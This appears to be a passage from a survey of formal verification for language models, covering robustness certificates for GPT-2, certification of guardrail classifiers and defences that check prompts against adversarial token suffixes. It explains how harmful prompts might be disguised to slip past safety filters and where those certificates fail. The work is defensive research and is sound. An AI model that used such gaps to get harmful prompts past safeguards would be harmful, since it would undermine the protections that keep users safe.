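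Checking all possible texts is not a feasible alternative. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that such a search is infeasible. It also notes that distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent tokens or sentences, do not match how a model behaves on strings.

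One solution is to allow only listed synonyms. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, there are 5^20 versions of the sentence, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can avoid checking each version separately by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a small region, then proving the property for every combination of points from those regions. Such a proof covers all the versions, but a counterexample may be a point between two words that corresponds to no text. The guarantee also depends on the synonym list, which may contain words that do not fit the context.

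The networks themselves add another difficulty. Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token should influence the others. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains that attention multiplies and divides quantities that are all uncertain at once, which ordinary feedforward networks do not do. Bounding each quantity separately loses a lot of information. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three attention weights:

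| Weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| s₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| s₃ | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These ranges allow s₂ to equal s₁, so a verifier cannot prove from them alone that the first token gets the most attention. But attention weights always add up to 1. Since s₁ is at least 0.5 and s₃ is at least 0.2, s₂ is at most 0.3, so s₁ is larger than s₂ by at least 0.2.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) extends certification to long texts, covering token and synonym changes, but only for small models not pretrained on general text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) computes fairness certificates for changes to embeddings. It represents the possible values as a zonotope, a flat-sided region whose shape reflects which values rise and fall together.

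### What a proved box says about sentences

The competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP, comes from two practical problems. In one, a chatbot must recognise when someone asks whether it is human, so that it can disclose that it is a machine. The other concerns medical questions, where a chatbot might give harmful advice. For each problem, a small network with 128 hidden ReLUs classifies sentences as positive or negative. Each specification requires the network to label every point in the box around one positive sentence's variants as positive.

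In 2026 the leading tools decided all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. These figures do not mean that an attacker can fool the networks on 61% of sentences. A toy version with two-number embeddings shows why. Suppose a sentence and its only variant have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the network answers "positive" whenever

x₂ ≥ x₁ − 0.5.

Both sentences get the right label. The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0), which the network labels negative, so the property is false even though no known sentence lies there. The benchmark's boxes have 30 dimensions and therefore about a billion corners, and only a few variants went into each box.

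A proof for one of the 418 boxes guarantees the positive label for every variant used to build the box and for any new sentence whose embedding falls inside it. But the proof does not cover the embedding model, Sentence-BERT. If Sentence-BERT places a harmless remark inside the box, among the medical questions, the proof guarantees that the network will label that remark as a medical question too.

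### Testing the filters around language models

Companies often place a guardrail classifier in front of a language model to detect harmful prompts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers to recognise toxic text, using the older models BERT and GPT-2 and the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They verified only the last layer of each classifier, which scores the prompt with a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal summary of it.

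They drew boxes around the summaries of 10,000 toxic prompts, either one large box or several smaller ones, and calculated the lowest score in each. The calculation requires no solver, because interval arithmetic is exact for a single weighted sum. Every arrangement of boxes contained a counterexample for all three classifiers, even when they lowered the detection threshold enough to catch every harmful prompt in their evaluation set.

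The results that Kezins and colleagues call safety holes are weak evidence that harmful prompts can get through. The lowest score in a box lies at the corner where every number takes its worst value at once. Suppose there are 768 numbers, each with a weight of 1 and each varying independently and evenly by up to 0.1 in either direction. The scores of typical prompts would then vary by about 1.6, while the corner would score 76.8 below the average. Kezins and colleagues rotated the boxes to fit the data more closely, which reduces the empty space but does not remove it. They could not turn any counterexample back into a prompt.

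The boxes can be too small as well as too large. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic prompts held back for testing, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

As an alternative, they fitted bell-shaped distributions to the summaries and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold. They report certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced missed prompts and false alarms. These figures hold for prompts drawn from the fitted distributions, but the fit is least reliable for the unusual prompts an attacker looks for.

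### Proofs about GPT-type models

Zhang and colleagues verified all of GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with 124 million parameters. The property is that the predicted next token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings changes by at most epsilon. To their knowledge, nobody had verified a complete pretrained language model of that size before.

The tested epsilon values, 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The perturbation set therefore contains no typed prompt except the original, so the certificate offers no protection against reworded prompts. It may still help researchers study the model's internal calculations, which was the main aim.

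These results are also not fully sound in the sense used for verifiers. Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues need a bound on the error of a linear approximation. They have a provable formula for this bound, but in practice they use a much smaller estimate from random samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which supports the estimate without proving it. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed on 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

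Zhang and colleagues have complete proofs for some of their first-layer results. Earlier researchers, using unmodified sentences, had identified two attention heads, small units inside the first layer, that both detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested these heads on 60 sentences with an epsilon of 0.0005. They proved that one head kept attending to the same word in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one.

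Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified GPT-2 one layer at a time. Researchers replace parts of a language model with simpler networks that are easier to read, and the paper proved limits on how far each replacement's output can differ from the original's. Taking these limits into account during training lowered the proved limit by about 90% in one layer.

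Linking the layers would require a proof that every output of one layer lies inside the input set already verified for the next. The verified sets are still too small for this, by a factor of five in the sixth layer. Each layer's input set currently comes from sampled paraphrases, so the separate proofs do not combine into a guarantee for the whole model.

Verification at larger distances might often just confirm that the model is not robust. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, since a sentence can often continue in several acceptable ways.

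Another approach is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a GPT-2-sized model and replaces one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program. It proves that the resulting circuit behaves as intended on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify unmodified GPT-2.

Work on larger models has begun. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* cites *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards a way of representing sets of values that suits large GPT models. Even a verifier that handled such models easily would need to check a better property than an unchanged next token, because harmful and harmless answers can each begin in many ways.

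### Certificates for prompts by voting and checking

Randomized smoothing can certify a text classifier without access to its internal calculations, by hiding random words instead of adding noise. Suppose the classifier labels many samples of a 20-word prompt, each showing only five randomly chosen words, and each label counts as one vote. If an attacker replaces one word, that word is hidden in 75% of the samples, so a class's vote share can fall by at most 25 percentage points. A class with more than 75% of the votes therefore stays in the lead. As with all smoothing, the guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote. It also covers changes that reverse the meaning, such as replacing "good" with "bad".

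Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues avoid that problem in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2024) by certifying only that harmful prompts stay detected. Their method runs a safety filter on the incoming prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter rejects any of them. Suppose someone disguises a harmful prompt by adding up to 20 tokens to the end. The method checks 21 versions, with 0 to 20 tokens deleted from the end. One of these is the original prompt, so the disguise fails if the filter recognises the original as harmful.

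The guarantee is easy to understand and applies to real text. But it is only as good as the filter's accuracy on undisguised prompts, and checking more versions gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt. The amount of computation also grows quickly. If the extra tokens may appear anywhere, a 100-token prompt with up to three of them has 166,751 versions to check. Ladner and Althoff cite this method as evidence that certified defences scale poorly.

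For ordinary variation in wording, a weaker guarantee may be enough. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning shift the average output of parts of the model in a consistent direction, and that correcting this shift makes more examples certifiable. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst wording.

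### Whether the problem is well enough defined

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that research on attacks has moved to a harder problem before solving the easier one. Image classifiers are still not robust to small changes after a decade of work, even though that problem is precisely defined. They argue that the problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

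For images, a program can check whether a change is within epsilon and whether the label is wrong. For a language model, somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and reasonable people may disagree. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may write. This vagueness affects verification researchers more than attack researchers, because verification cannot start without a formal specification, while attacks can be studied with imperfect definitions, for instance by asking people to rate the answers.

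### Proof-based AI safety

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part in making advanced AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

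They argue that tests alone cannot give strong enough assurance for systems whose failures could be catastrophic. The competition's drone benchmark has the same structure on a small scale, and its world model is the network that approximates the drone's motion.

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the gap between model and world. He argues that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never harm anyone would require a formal account of how any DNA sequence could affect a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model, so the dispute is about how good such models can become and how soon.

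So far, the results for language models support the critics on scale. The largest model Zhang and colleagues tested has 355 million parameters, and Kezins and colleagues verified only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. However, a proof-based approach does not have to verify a whole language model. The model could generate a plan or a program, and a separate tool could check that output before anyone uses it. Checking a program for memory errors is practical because "no memory errors" has an exact definition, but checking that a plan will harm nobody still requires a formal definition of harm and a model of everyone the plan might affect.
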